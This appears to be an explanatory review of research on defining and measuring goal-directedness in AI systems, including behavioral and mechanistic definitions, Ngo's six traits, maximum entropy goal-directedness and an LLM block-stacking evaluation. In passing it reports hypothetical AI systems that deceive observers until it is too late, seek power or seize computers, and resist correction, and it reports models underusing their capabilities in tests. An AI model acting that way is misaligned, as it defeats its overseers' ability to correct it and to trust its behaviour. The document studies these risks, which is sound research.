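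1. We want to know how goal-directed a system is because this helps us predict how safe and how competitive it will be.
2. Safety and competitiveness depend only on what the system does, not on what is inside it.
3. Systems that differ in goal-directedness also differ in safety or competitiveness.
4. So two systems that behave identically in every situation are equally goal-directed.

If two systems always act alike, they are equally safe and equally competitive, so by the third premise they can't differ in goal-directedness. Shimi acknowledged that he was assuming the third premise, but he found it plausible because safety and performance seem to vary so much with goal-directedness.

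Shimi didn't claim that the idea was new, since Dennett had said much the same about beliefs and desires. He wrote the post because, like other people, he had made the mistake of looking for a goal inside the neural network or program, as if it had to be stored somewhere. He wanted researchers to define goal-directedness as though they knew everything the system would ever do, and then study its code or weights to work out whether it meets the definition.

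### Two players that make the same moves

Shimi's conclusion covers only systems that act alike in every situation, so Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs are not a counterexample to it. The programs make the same moves under the ordinary rules, yet it is natural to say that the one running minimax is trying to win and that the lookup table isn't. Because the table fails once the rules change, Shimi can agree that the minimax program is more goal-directed. His reason would be how it plays under the new rules, not the search that produces its moves.

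A bigger table makes a harder case. There are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill nine squares with crosses, noughts and blanks. Now let the rules vary. Any selection of the board's eight lines may count, which gives 2⁸ = 256 selections, and completing a line may either win or lose. That makes 512 different games, and

$$512 \times 19{,}683 = 10{,}077{,}696$$

combinations of a game and a position. A table with ten million entries fits easily on a phone, and it could store the minimax program's move for every combination. The two programs would then play all 512 games identically.

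The two programs are equally goal-directed in these games by Shimi's argument. The 2019 definition separates them because the table has no candidates to search. Shimi's verdict is the useful one for someone playing against them, since both programs exploit the same mistakes. It is still uncomfortable, because the table's skill comes from a search done earlier by another program. A programmer would have to run minimax on all ten million combinations to fill in the table.

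The two programs differ again on a four-by-four board. There are 3¹⁶ ways to fill its squares, or about 43 million. The minimax program needs only a description of the new game, though it may take a long time over each move, while the table needs millions of new entries for this one set of rules. To match a generally capable system in every possible situation, a table would have to be infinite or too large to build.

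One commenter thought this made the comparison worthless. They didn't see how anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that always act alike without both doing basically the same thinking. They compared Shimi to someone who interrupts a rocket builder. The builder needs to know that an engine is longer than a door handle, and this person objects that both would shrink to the same length at the speed of light, so the builder needs a better concept of length. The commenter thought that a concept of length can be good enough for building rockets without covering that case, and that a concept of goal-directedness can likewise be good enough without covering infinite tables.

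### Anger

The same commenter had attacked the argument more directly. The commenter was probably Ngo, because Shimi (2021) thanked him for his comments on the subject in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, and the objection matches the view Ngo published that September.

Knowing whether someone is angry helps people judge whether that person is safe to be around. But two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous, because one of them may be too tired to start a fight. So a trait can help predict what people do without determining it. Suppose the chance that someone throws a punch is their anger multiplied by their energy. Someone with anger 0.8 and energy 0.25 has a 0.2 chance of throwing one, and so does someone with anger 0.4 and energy 0.5. These two people are equally dangerous but not equally angry, a combination that Shimi's third premise rules out.

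The commenter also doubted that anyone could define anger by behavior. Angry people often fantasize about punching someone, and people can pretend to be angry when they aren't. Both facts are hard to describe if anger is a pattern of behavior rather than an inner state. The commenter expected the same problem in defining goal-directedness by behavior.

Shimi replied that if he only wants to predict whether you will punch him, he should define your anger by your behavior. If you would act exactly the same whether you were really angry or pretending, the difference doesn't matter for this prediction. He said he was making this claim only under the assumption that he had full knowledge of what you would do in all situations at all times, and he agreed that nobody could have such knowledge.

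The argument depends heavily on this assumption. After a good night's sleep, both people in the example might have an energy of 1, and their chances of throwing a punch would be 0.8 and 0.4. Anyone who knew how each behaves both tired and rested could tell who was angrier. A person's complete behavior contains far more information than their behavior on one evening, and the pretender would have to keep up the act in all circumstances, including those where a truly angry person lashes out.

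On rereading, Shimi admitted that his argument from prediction probably failed. He still wanted to call two systems equally goal-directed if they behave the same. Without the numbered premises to support it, this conclusion is a choice about how to use the word "goal-directed".

A second commenter raised a different objection. Goals may be a cause of behavior, so we can't conclude anything about how to define them from the fact that harm depends only on behavior. By analogy, whether a woman can reach a high shelf depends on her height, and her parents' heights help predict hers, but it doesn't follow that their heights depend only on hers. The commenter added that an AI without goals could be dangerous, as nuclear weapons are, by making large changes too quickly for anyone to stop. Shimi accepted these criticisms but disagreed with the commenter's suggestion that the main reason to study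 goal-directedness is to understand what humans want, because his questions were about AI.

Someone else raised the problem of the twitching robot, which is that behavior alone is compatible with any goal. Shimi answered that he had always meant behavior seen through Dennett's intentional stance, which makes strong assumptions about what counts as sensibly pursuing a goal. That answers the objection, but it means he wasn't quite defending a definition based on behavior alone.

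### What Shimi kept in 2021

In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi called much of what he had written on the subject over the previous year "confused and confusing". He said readers could have taken him for a behaviorist, someone who thinks mental states don't exist because explanations don't need them. He wrote that this view would not even fit the intentional stance, since Dennett does ascribe beliefs and desires to systems, based on their behavior and circumstances. He also didn't think researchers should ignore a model's internal structure, since knowing it is probably the only practical way to predict what the model will do. He had come to see more value in asking what a system would be justified in believing, given its training data and learning algorithm.

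Shimi still gave priority to describing behavior. People who worry about goal-directed AI have in mind a range of behaviors, such as resisting correction, and he wanted a better account of that range. He wrote that, at the time, he could not always tell whether a goal-directed system would do a given thing. Even someone who prefers to define goal-directedness by structure needs this account, because the point of the structure is that it makes the system behave in certain ways. He said he would turn to other approaches if nobody could make the range of behaviors precise, but he hadn't seen a convincing argument that it was impossible.

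A reader of the 2021 post asked how any range of behaviors could be typical of goal-directed systems, when such a system might do anything for a while to deceive people. Shimi first answered that such a system would eventually have to behave in a goal-directed way, or it wouldn't achieve its goal. That is true, but a deceptive lander would first do so on the moon, when it is too late for that to help. Shimi also said he wasn't sure anyone could detect deception.

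### Why Ngo wanted a definition of thinking

Ngo was writing about how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, might gain too much power over people. It might seek power as a means to another goal or for its own sake, or people might give it power it never sought. Most of the debate had been about power as a means. Ngo pointed out that this worry applies only to systems whose goals are large enough for power to be useful, and which pursue power even when that leads to extreme outcomes. He wanted to know what such a system would be like and how likely people were to build one.

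Like Mikulik, he began by separating what a system was selected to do well from what it wants. Evolution gave insects the instincts to support complex societies, but no insect has such a society as its goal. An AI might likewise trade stocks well enough to get rich without understanding how its trades affect society.

He then rejected three accounts of what it means for a system to have a goal of its own. Expected utility maximization is too broad, because practically any behavior maximizes some utility function, as he had argued in his 2019 post on coherence. The intentional stance helps only if you already know which goals a system is likely to have. People know this about each other and about chess programs, but a neural network with a trillion parameters may be very different. One reader disagreed, because they thought goals have a special structure, such as being simple to state, so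 there aren't too many to consider.

Both accounts also have trouble with systems that pursue a goal badly. Suppose a beginner at chess leaves her queen where her opponent can take it. Someone who wanted to lose the queen would make the same move. To tell a blunder from a sacrifice, you need to know what she was thinking. Ngo concluded that a definition has to describe a system's thinking, not only its inputs and outputs.

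The 2019 definition does describe thinking, and Ngo called it a promising start. But he found the phrase "explicitly represented" tricky and asked what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He also complained that the definition puts gradient descent, which has no plan, in the same class as a person who can spend years on a degree for a job that doesn't exist yet.

### Six traits

Ngo proposed six traits instead. Each is a matter of degree, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another.

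| Trait | A system high on it | A system low on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its actions affect the world | A physics model with a detailed picture of the world that leaves out itself and its own outputs |
| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering system that only considers solving one subproblem and then the next |
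| Consequentialism | Chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes | A system that mostly follows rules about which actions are allowed |
| Scale | Takes account of effects far away and far in the future | A system that cares only about small, nearby events |
| Coherence | Works as a whole toward the plan it judges best | A person torn between an impulse and a considered decision |
| Flexibility | Changes its plan when circumstances change | A system that makes one plan and keeps carrying it out after it has stopped making sense |

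Ngo applied the list to several examples. A calculator probably has none of the traits. A satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, since it reroutes drivers around congested roads. Most animals have some self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence, while AGI as people traditionally imagine it has all six traits. Humans are far from fully consequentialist, because they often follow moral rules regardless of the outcome. One reader thought Ngo had understated this, since people also act from habit, instinct and imitation.

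The list also applies to groups. A company of specialists might plan further ahead than any of its members, but it might lose coherence if the members compete with each other.

A chess engine shows why a single number wouldn't be enough. An ordinary engine looks many moves ahead and picks the move that leads to the positions it rates highest.

| Trait | Chess engine | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
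| Self-awareness | Very low | It represents the pieces, but not the computer it runs on or the person it is playing |
| Planning | High, within chess | It compares huge numbers of move sequences, but nothing except moves |
| Consequentialism | High | It will give up a queen if the resulting position is good enough |
| Scale | Very low | Nothing counts for it after the game ends |
| Coherence | High | The whole program serves a single choice of move |
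| Flexibility | High, within chess | It plans again after every reply, but does nothing about a failing power supply |

The 2019 definition only classifies the engine as an optimizer, while the six traits add some information about danger. Chess engines became superhuman without ever trying to take memory from other programs. Their low scores for self-awareness and scale explain this, because an engine doesn't represent other programs and its goals concern only the board.

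The example also exposes a weakness. When a reader doubted that a goal-directed agent must keep one goal forever, Ngo answered that we should call a system a goal-directed agent if it scores highly on most of the traits, even if not perfectly on all. The chess engine scores highly on four of the six, though only within chess, so it arguably counts by this rule. Yet its low scores on the other two are what make it harmless. Ngo claimed only that the list was a good starting point, not that it was precise or complete.

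The reader also complained that self-awareness, planning and consequentialism together amount to "an optimizer in disguise". A system that decides which plan is best needs some standard for judging plans, which seems to bring back the explicit objective. Ngo replied that his version requires a system to represent the values of its choices, not an objective function, and said he didn't know how much of an improvement that was. The difference matters little for the chess engine, but it may matter more for people, because a man choosing between two jobs can feel that one is better without having a general formula for good jobs.

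Scale caused the most confusion. Ngo explained it with the example of someone who wants a coffee and could order ten to make it slightly more likely that at least one arrives. Hardly anyone does this, partly to save money, but also because people think of the task as getting a coffee, not as maximizing the probability of having one, and going to extremes doesn't occur to them. He thought an AI might treat all its goals this way.

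In his mathematical example, programmers reward an AI each time it solves a maths problem, and it never has a chance to acquire more computers during training. It may end up with the goal of solving problems by thinking about them, or by any means possible. Both goals would earn the same reward, as "door" and "red thing" did in the maze, but only the second gives the AI a reason to seize computers later. One reader would have described these as two degrees of agency directed at the same goal, rather than two goals. Either way, the difference is in how the AI thinks about the task, and its record in training doesn't reveal it.

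### What an engineer can learn from finite tests

Despite their different starting points, Shimi and Ngo both rejected the idea that maximizing some utility function is enough to have a goal. Both thought that goal-directedness comes in degrees, though Shimi hoped at best for a partial order, in which some pairs of systems can't be ranked. He also agreed with the commenter on his 2020 post that a complete formal definition was probably impossible, and that in practice researchers would have to look inside the system.

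Part of the dispute was about words. Shimi used "internal structure" to mean things like source code and the physical states of a brain. The commenter meant a more abstract description of the system's thinking, and gave the example of AlphaGo. The full program searches through possible continuations of the game and uses a network to evaluate positions. That network is very good at Go even without the search. It would be hard to tell from watching games that the full program and the network alone are doing different kinds of thinking. Knowing this helps you make better predictions about positions you haven't seen. For example, you might expect the network alone to go wrong more often when the outcome depends on one long, exact sequence of moves.

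Shimi could accept all of this and say that the better predictions are predictions about behavior. What he couldn't offer an engineer is the complete behavior that his definition refers to. Suppose an engineer runs 1,000 tests and the system passes them all. If situations in use come from the same source as the tests, she can be 95% confident that it will fail in fewer than about 0.3% of them, because

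$$(1-0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.05.$$

If they come from a different source, this calculation tells her nothing. All 1,000 tests of Barnett's lander might have had a red pad.

She can still use Shimi's approach to choose which tests to run. If being goal-directed means continuing to pursue the same outcome as conditions change, she should change the conditions one at a time and see which outcome the system keeps pursuing. These tests won't show how the system behaves in conditions she didn't think of.

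Ngo's traits give an engineer reasons to expect certain behavior in those conditions. Ngo thought that agency doesn't come automatically with intelligence, and that a system would have to develop it in training. He compared a model trained only to answer questions to the human visual system, which does very useful work without having goals. Training in a complex world full of competitors would reward making long plans and changing them quickly. An engineer who knows how a system was trained can therefore make an informed guess about each trait before running any test. The list doesn't include a way to measure self-awareness or scale from a network's weights, or a score above which she should worry.

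In a later exchange with Shimi, Ngo gave three reasons for preferring a definition that connects goal-directedness to training. There were no AGIs to observe, so the question was how they might become goal-directed. A deceptive system's behavior could be misleading. And anyone who built a dangerously goal-directed system would need to know what in its training had made it that way. Shimi thought this was the wrong order, because you can't ask which kinds of training produce a property until you can check whether a system has it.

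Ngo's argument seems stronger from the engineer's position, since she always knows something about the training but never knows the complete behavior. Shimi's point still limits what the engineer can conclude, because she can't confirm a guess about a trait that nobody knows how to check.

### Two properties with one name

In 2021 *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* proposed treating the two readings as separate properties. The post came from research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, with guidance from Hubinger. A system is behaviorally goal-directed if describing it as pursuing a goal predicts its actions better than other explanations do. It is mechanistically goal-directed if such a description predicts its internal workings, which roughly means that researchers could separate the system into a goal and a process that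 pursues the goal.

An analogy from computer science supports the split. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and then accepts or rejects the string. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads to exactly one next state, while in a nondeterministic one it may lead to several. Every nondeterministic automaton has a deterministic equivalent that accepts the same strings but may be much larger. For instance, accepting exactly those strings of 0s and 1s whose tenth symbol from the end is a 1 takes 11 states in a nondeterministic automaton and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in a deterministic one.

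Both machines give the same answers, so nondeterminism can't be a fact about answers alone. But the pattern of answers is much simpler to describe with the 11-state machine. Under the definitions in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, the 1,024-state machine would therefore be nondeterministic in behavior and deterministic in mechanism. The tic-tac-toe table with ten million entries is a similar case. The shortest description of its moves, by far, is "It plays to win under whatever rules are in force", so it is behaviorally goal-directed across the 512 games. It isn't mechanistically goal-directed, because it only looks up each move in the table.

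The two readings also treat foresight differently. Reinforcement learning programs often multiply a reward by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward 100 steps away keeps less than 0.003% of its value, and with a factor of 0.999 it keeps about 90%. Programs with these two factors would act very differently even if they were otherwise identical inside. For this reason, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* leaves foresight out of the mechanistic property, though it accepts that far-sighted systems are more dangerous. Shimi found this odd because he thought foresight belonged more to the structure than to the behavior. Ngo's list includes foresight as "scale".

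The post conjectures that, for sufficiently complicated goals and sufficiently varied environments, a system that is goal-directed in its behavior will also be goal-directed in its mechanism. Under this conjecture, if the system reliably achieves its goal, it will contain an explicit optimization process, and if an observer would have thought the goal likely in advance, the system will represent that goal explicitly. Barnett's lander is at least somewhat goal-directed in its behavior and not at all in its mechanism, but it doesn't refute the conjecture because its environment is simple. Hubinger suspects that every seriously worrying model does some kind of search, which is close to expecting the conjecture to hold for those models. The post doesn't prove the conjecture, and it lists open questions, including how much optimization a set of heuristics can store in advance.

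Later researchers kept the division but disagreed about what to do with it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues published a formal measure of goal-directedness in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Rajcic and Søgaard examined the assumptions behind both approaches in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) and concluded that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes interventions to distinguish systems that store goals from systems that only appear to have them.

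Shimi mostly agreed with the 2021 post's conjectures, at least for sufficiently competent systems, but he objected to one of its examples. The post said that a maze-solver could behave the same way whether it used good heuristics or a depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before backing up to try another. Shimi replied that the two would behave the same only in situations where someone had tested them.

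An example of two maze-solving robots supports his claim. One keeps its left hand on the wall, and the other runs a depth-first search, trying the leftmost path first and remembering where it has been. In a maze without loops, they take the same steps. But if the exit is inside a ring of corridors whose inner walls don't touch the outer ones, the wall-follower may circle forever, while the searching robot recognizes squares it has already visited and tries another way.

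## Attempts to supply a test for goal-directedness

Calling the searching robot goal-directed, but not the wall-follower, requires a test. The writers who wanted to drop the 2019 requirement of internal search did not have one, which left them open to criticism. If a system is goal-directed whenever some utility function fits its behavior, then every system is goal-directed, as Shah's construction showed, and the term excludes nothing. If goal-directedness instead depends on whether people see the behavior as aimed at something, then people with different intuitions will disagree and have no way to settle it. A crisp test would have to exclude some systems and give the same result no matter who applied it.

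### Complaints from the period

Shah admitted that fuzzy intuitions defined his category of goal-directed behavior. In a review of Shah's coherence post, Filan accepted its main argument, listed questions that it raised and guessed at the answers. He said that a better definition of goal-directedness would make him much less confused. When he later reread the review, he couldn't work out why he had given one of his answers. A reply pointed out that the phrase "random utility-maximizer" was ambiguous, and that his answer made sense if the utility function was drawn at random from all those defined over histories.

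Other readers disagreed even about simple objects. One commenter wrote that the twitching robot is goal-directed if its maker built it to twitch, and that a bottle cap is good at keeping things in, whereas a person may just act and later make up a story about having had a goal. Another replied that this commenter was using "goal-directed" in several senses at once and holding people to a higher standard than bottle caps, since people keep themselves fed and rested, which is harder than anything a thermostat does. Neither commenter had a procedure that could have shown the other to be wrong.

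### Does internal search have a crisp test?

Inspecting a program's code mostly works as a test for goal-directedness when people can read the code. A reader can find the parts of the minimax program that try out moves and score them, but will find neither in the lookup table.

Trained networks are harder to classify. Barnett and one of his commenters disagreed about whether an objective spread across a network's weights is "explicitly represented". Demski found no clear boundary between searching and looking things up. Hubinger held that an objective can come in pieces joined by a switch statement, but if that is right, a long list of rules starts to look like an objective.

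In a later discussion about the meaning of "inner alignment", one participant doubted that optimizers differ clearly from other AIs, since an AI that does a task well is in some sense optimizing for doing it well. The other participant wanted to keep the narrow definition. They thought that mathematical precision was too much to ask and that it was enough to point to typical optimizing algorithms and say "stuff like that". They contrasted memorizing which actions did well in similar situations with predicting the consequences of each action and ranking them.

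The contrast is clear for a lookup table and a chess engine, but "stuff like that" appeals to intuition, as Shah's account does, so the criticism applies to both sides. The narrow definition still has an advantage, because everyone who uses it will exclude the twitching robot and the lookup table, whereas people who used the looser definition in 2019 disagreed about the robot.

### The description that predicts best

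Fernandez tried to turn the looser notion of goal-directedness into a rule. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a system seems goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to model it as maximizing expected utility, with a particular utility function and particular beliefs. The utility function has to make the system easier to predict, not just fit its behavior.

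Treating a system as goal-directed might save effort, as when people predict a chess program's next move without working through its code. It might also make the program needed to predict the system shorter. A Python program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible twitch, and pick the twitch that scores best on a utility function made to fit the robot. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so by this test the robot isn't goal-directed.

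This answers the first half of the criticism, because a tailor-made utility function always exists but rarely helps anyone predict anything. Fernandez admitted that the second half remains, since the effort a prediction takes depends on who makes it, and a program's length depends on the programming language. Fernandez replied that people have fairly similar abilities, and that switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits. This is because you can run any program in another language by putting a fixed-length translator in front of it.

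That helps only when the difference in length is large. Suppose the translators between two languages are 1,000 bits long in each direction. If the goal-based program is 5,000 bits shorter than the mechanical one in the first language, it will be shorter in the second language too. If it is only 50 bits shorter, the mechanical program may be the shorter one in the second language.

Shah replied that the idea was close to one of his own and useful for explaining what people mean by goal-directedness, but that it "proves too much" as an argument for AI risk. For many people without technical training, the best model they have of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal. Shah said many of his relatives talk about their laptops this way, and asked whether they should worry that the laptops will take over the world.

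A commenter answered that the definition is also supposed to explain why a mouse seems like an agent, and that it would be a bad definition if it implied that mice are dangerous. On this view, a system is more dangerous when your best model of it has more optimization power. That separates having a goal from being dangerous, which seems right, but it still implies that the laptop has a goal. The version based on program length handles the laptop better because the result doesn't depend on what the owner knows. But no general method can find the shortest program that predicts a given system, so nobody could apply this version exactly.

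Another commenter liked that the definition was closely tied to behavior people worry about, such as deceiving us and turning on us later, but doubted that it would help with a proposed AI design. To apply it, you would have to predict what the AI will do and compare this with what various utility maximizers would do. If you could predict that, you could just check whether the AI deceives anyone. Filan found the theory uncompelling. As it stands, the user of Fernandez's rule has to supply the candidate utility functions, the candidate beliefs, and either a particular observer or a programming language.

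### Agents and devices

A similar comparison already existed in a form that a computer could carry out. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg compare two kinds of description. A device description maps a system's inputs directly to its outputs, and an agent description specifies a function that the system optimizes. They then apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. If both kinds are equally likely at the start,

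$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behavior})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d},$$

where *M*<sub>g</sub> is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, give to the observed behavior, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is the same for the device descriptions. The average needs a weight for each description. One option is to give a description of length ℓ bits a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so that every extra bit halves it.

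In an example with invented numbers, a key-seeking network makes 12 moves in a grid. The agent description, "it takes a shortest route to the nearest key", is 10 bits long. At every step there are two equally short routes, so this description gives each actual move a probability of ½. The device description, a set of rules about walls and keys, is 26 bits long and predicts every move exactly. For simplicity, these are the only two descriptions.

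| Assumptions | Agent: weight × fit | Device: weight × fit | Probability that it is an agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 moves, even odds at the start | 2⁻¹⁰ × 2⁻¹² = 2⁻²² | 2⁻²⁶ × 1 = 2⁻²⁶ | 94% |
| Same moves, but 1% of such systems are agents | 2⁻²² | 2⁻²⁶ | 14% |
| Same moves, even odds, goal's length counts double | 2⁻²⁰ × 2⁻¹² = 2⁻³² | 2⁻²⁶ | 1.5% |
| 24 moves, even odds | 2⁻¹⁰ × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻³⁴ | 2⁻²⁶ | 0.4% |

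The network does the same thing in the first three rows, and only the observer's starting assumptions change. In the last row, further evidence overrides the original assumption. Orseau and colleagues point out that the starting weights matter less the longer the system acts. But this happens only if the two descriptions make different predictions. "It plays to win" and a full copy of the ten-million-entry tic-tac-toe table predict the same moves in all 512 games, so the choice between them depends on the starting weights no matter how many games you watch.

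Orseau and colleagues suggest counting a goal's length double as one way to compensate for a problem that arises if the weights also penalize long computations. A device description is then penalized for all its calculations, while an agent description is not penalized for its planning, so everything may look like an agent. If the weights depend only on length, the opposite problem arises. A device description can contain a complete planner plus a goal, so it never has to exceed the agent description by more than the planner's length.

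To test the method, they moved a triangle around a small walled grid containing four colored balloons. The agent descriptions were "it wants to reach the red balloon" and the same for green, blue and magenta. In the device descriptions, each move depended on the previous move and on what was directly in front of the triangle. The scores below are negative logarithms of the path's probability under each kind of description, so a lower score means a better fit.

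| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (92%) |

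These verdicts match most people's intuitions, and the third row shows that a clumsy agent can still count as an agent. But the wall-follower could not have counted as one, because the goal people might naturally think it has, avoiding walls, was not among the four goals.

On another path, the triangle set off toward one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. The device descriptions scored 64.49. The agent descriptions scored 92.14 if the triangle had to keep one goal throughout, and 30.30 if it could change goals on the way. Lower scores are better, so the odds favor a device by about a trillion to one if the observer assumes a fixed goal, and an agent by about 700 trillion to one if the observer allows the goal to change.

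The method does not require a system to use search. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's network playing without the tree search. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

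This method answers the first half of the criticism because it classifies some systems as devices. It answers the second half only for observers who agree on the goals, the device descriptions, the weights and a model of the environment. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the resulting probability subjective.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the starting odds by measuring how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices. For each level of success at the goal, they take the most random policy that reaches that level. This randomness is called entropy, so the measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A system can therefore count as pursuing a goal even if it pursues it badly.

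When a system makes a series of choices among *n* actions and can see the state *s* of its environment, the measure for a policy π and a utility function *U* is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{n}\right)\right].$$

Here π<sub>β</sub> is the model of a system that pursues *U*, and β is its competence. At β = 0 the model acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The second logarithm is the score you would get by guessing, so the measure is the improvement over guessing.

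In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best model of this mouse also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Its average score is

$$0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2\approx-0.50,$$

while guessing scores ln ½ ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that flips a coin gets 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the measure shows how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, and add that anyone who dislikes this outcome can give such a mouse a negative score instead.

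They also address the problem that every policy maximizes something, by letting the user choose which features of the world the utility function may depend on. The user can leave out the system's own actions. A robot with a fixed pattern of twitches gets the highest possible score when measured against its own movements, but zero when measured against the weather outside, which its twitches don't affect. The text a language model writes is likewise its own action, so measuring the model's goal-directedness toward that text would not be very informative.

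The difficulty then lies in choosing the features. If a system is strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low, so a low score doesn't show that the system has no goals. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise treating the score as the evidence that a particular set of features provides.

The score also depends on the task. Ten choices like the mouse's allow a maximum of about 6.9 instead of 0.69, so you can't directly compare scores from tasks of different sizes. In a grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area from one square to four and scored the best policy each time. The score for the official goal fell as the target grew, because more policies would have reached it anyway. When they searched by computer for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high. The policy always went to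 the nearest target squares, so "reach those squares" described it better than the official goal did.

That experiment shows how the measure might reveal an unintended goal, but only if the environment separates that goal from the intended one. In the training mazes with red doors, "go to doors" and "go to red things" would get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a score applies to the conditions in which it was measured. They suggest that changing those conditions could distinguish a true goal from one that only correlates with it, but leave this to future work. They also prove that if all of a system's influence on a distant outcome passes through a nearer one, the system will appear at least as directed at the nearer outcome as at the distant one. Observers therefore don't have to look arbitrarily far ahead, but a high score can't show whether the system pursues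 the nearer outcome for its own sake.

The measure requires a set of features or utility functions and an environment in which other policies can run. Two researchers who use the same inputs will get the same number for a known utility function. When the utility function is unknown, the computation may miss the best one, so the result is only a lower bound. The measure also has no threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed.

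### Trying hard at a given goal

A system can fail at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able, and measures based on performance confuse the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's capabilities for a given goal. Shah is among the co-authors. Their formula is

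$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual performance}-\text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of capabilities}-\text{random performance}}.$$

A score of 1 means the model does as well as it can, and 0 means it does no better than it would by acting at random. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly.

The tasks involve stacking blocks in a text-based world. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure it as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10% of the height. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. To measure its capability, Everitt and colleagues first have it estimate one block's height in a separate task and record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 builders that make similar errors and always stack the two blocks that seem tallest.

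Suppose there are four blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Given its measuring skill, a model ought to average 16.8 cm, but it averages 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15) ÷ (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

Three other tasks ask the model to divide the blocks into two towers of similar height. In the first, the model knows the heights and only has to choose the best division. In the second, it also has to build the towers while the program replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The third is like the second, but the model also has to measure the blocks. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three to five blocks and 30 runs per task.

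Most of the models did not fully use their capabilities. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the towers, so they got lower scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

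The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a property of the model. To check whether long conversations explained the drop in performance, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task. In a separate test, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but didn't bring it close to full use of its capabilities.

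This test is more practical than the earlier ones, but narrower. It measures how hard a model works at the goal in its instructions. Everitt and colleagues state that they do not measure goals acquired in training, which are the concern of inner alignment. A model that had learned the goal of finishing quickly would get a low score for stacking blocks, and the score wouldn't show that this other goal was the reason.

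The researchers also had to break the task into parts and assume that a small part takes less motivation than the whole. For three of the tasks, they had to prompt the models to consider that their first idea might not be the best. As a simpler sign of persistence, they tried counting how often a model measures a block, but weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same output, so a high count could mean either that a model was trying hard or that it was stuck.

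### The case against an objective measure

In August 2025 Rajcic and Søgaard argued that nobody could fix these problems completely, because the result always depends on how the observer models the system. They start with some odd cases for MEG. If there is no cheese in the maze, no choice is better than any other, so a mouse looking for cheese can't be distinguished from one wandering about. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse that wants to reach the black hole can't be distinguished from one that doesn't.

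MEG can give both mice a score of zero, but this doesn't seem to be a serious problem. If the score is interpreted as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend, it should be zero when the situation provides none. A mouse that scores zero may still want cheese very badly, and putting cheese in the maze would test this.

The same behavior can fit goals that are more or less specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or to stop another mouse from getting it. You can always make the description more detailed, and Rajcic and Søgaard argue that it is very hard to say in general which version is right. You can rule out some versions by replacing the cheese with another food or bringing in a second mouse, but more than one will always remain.

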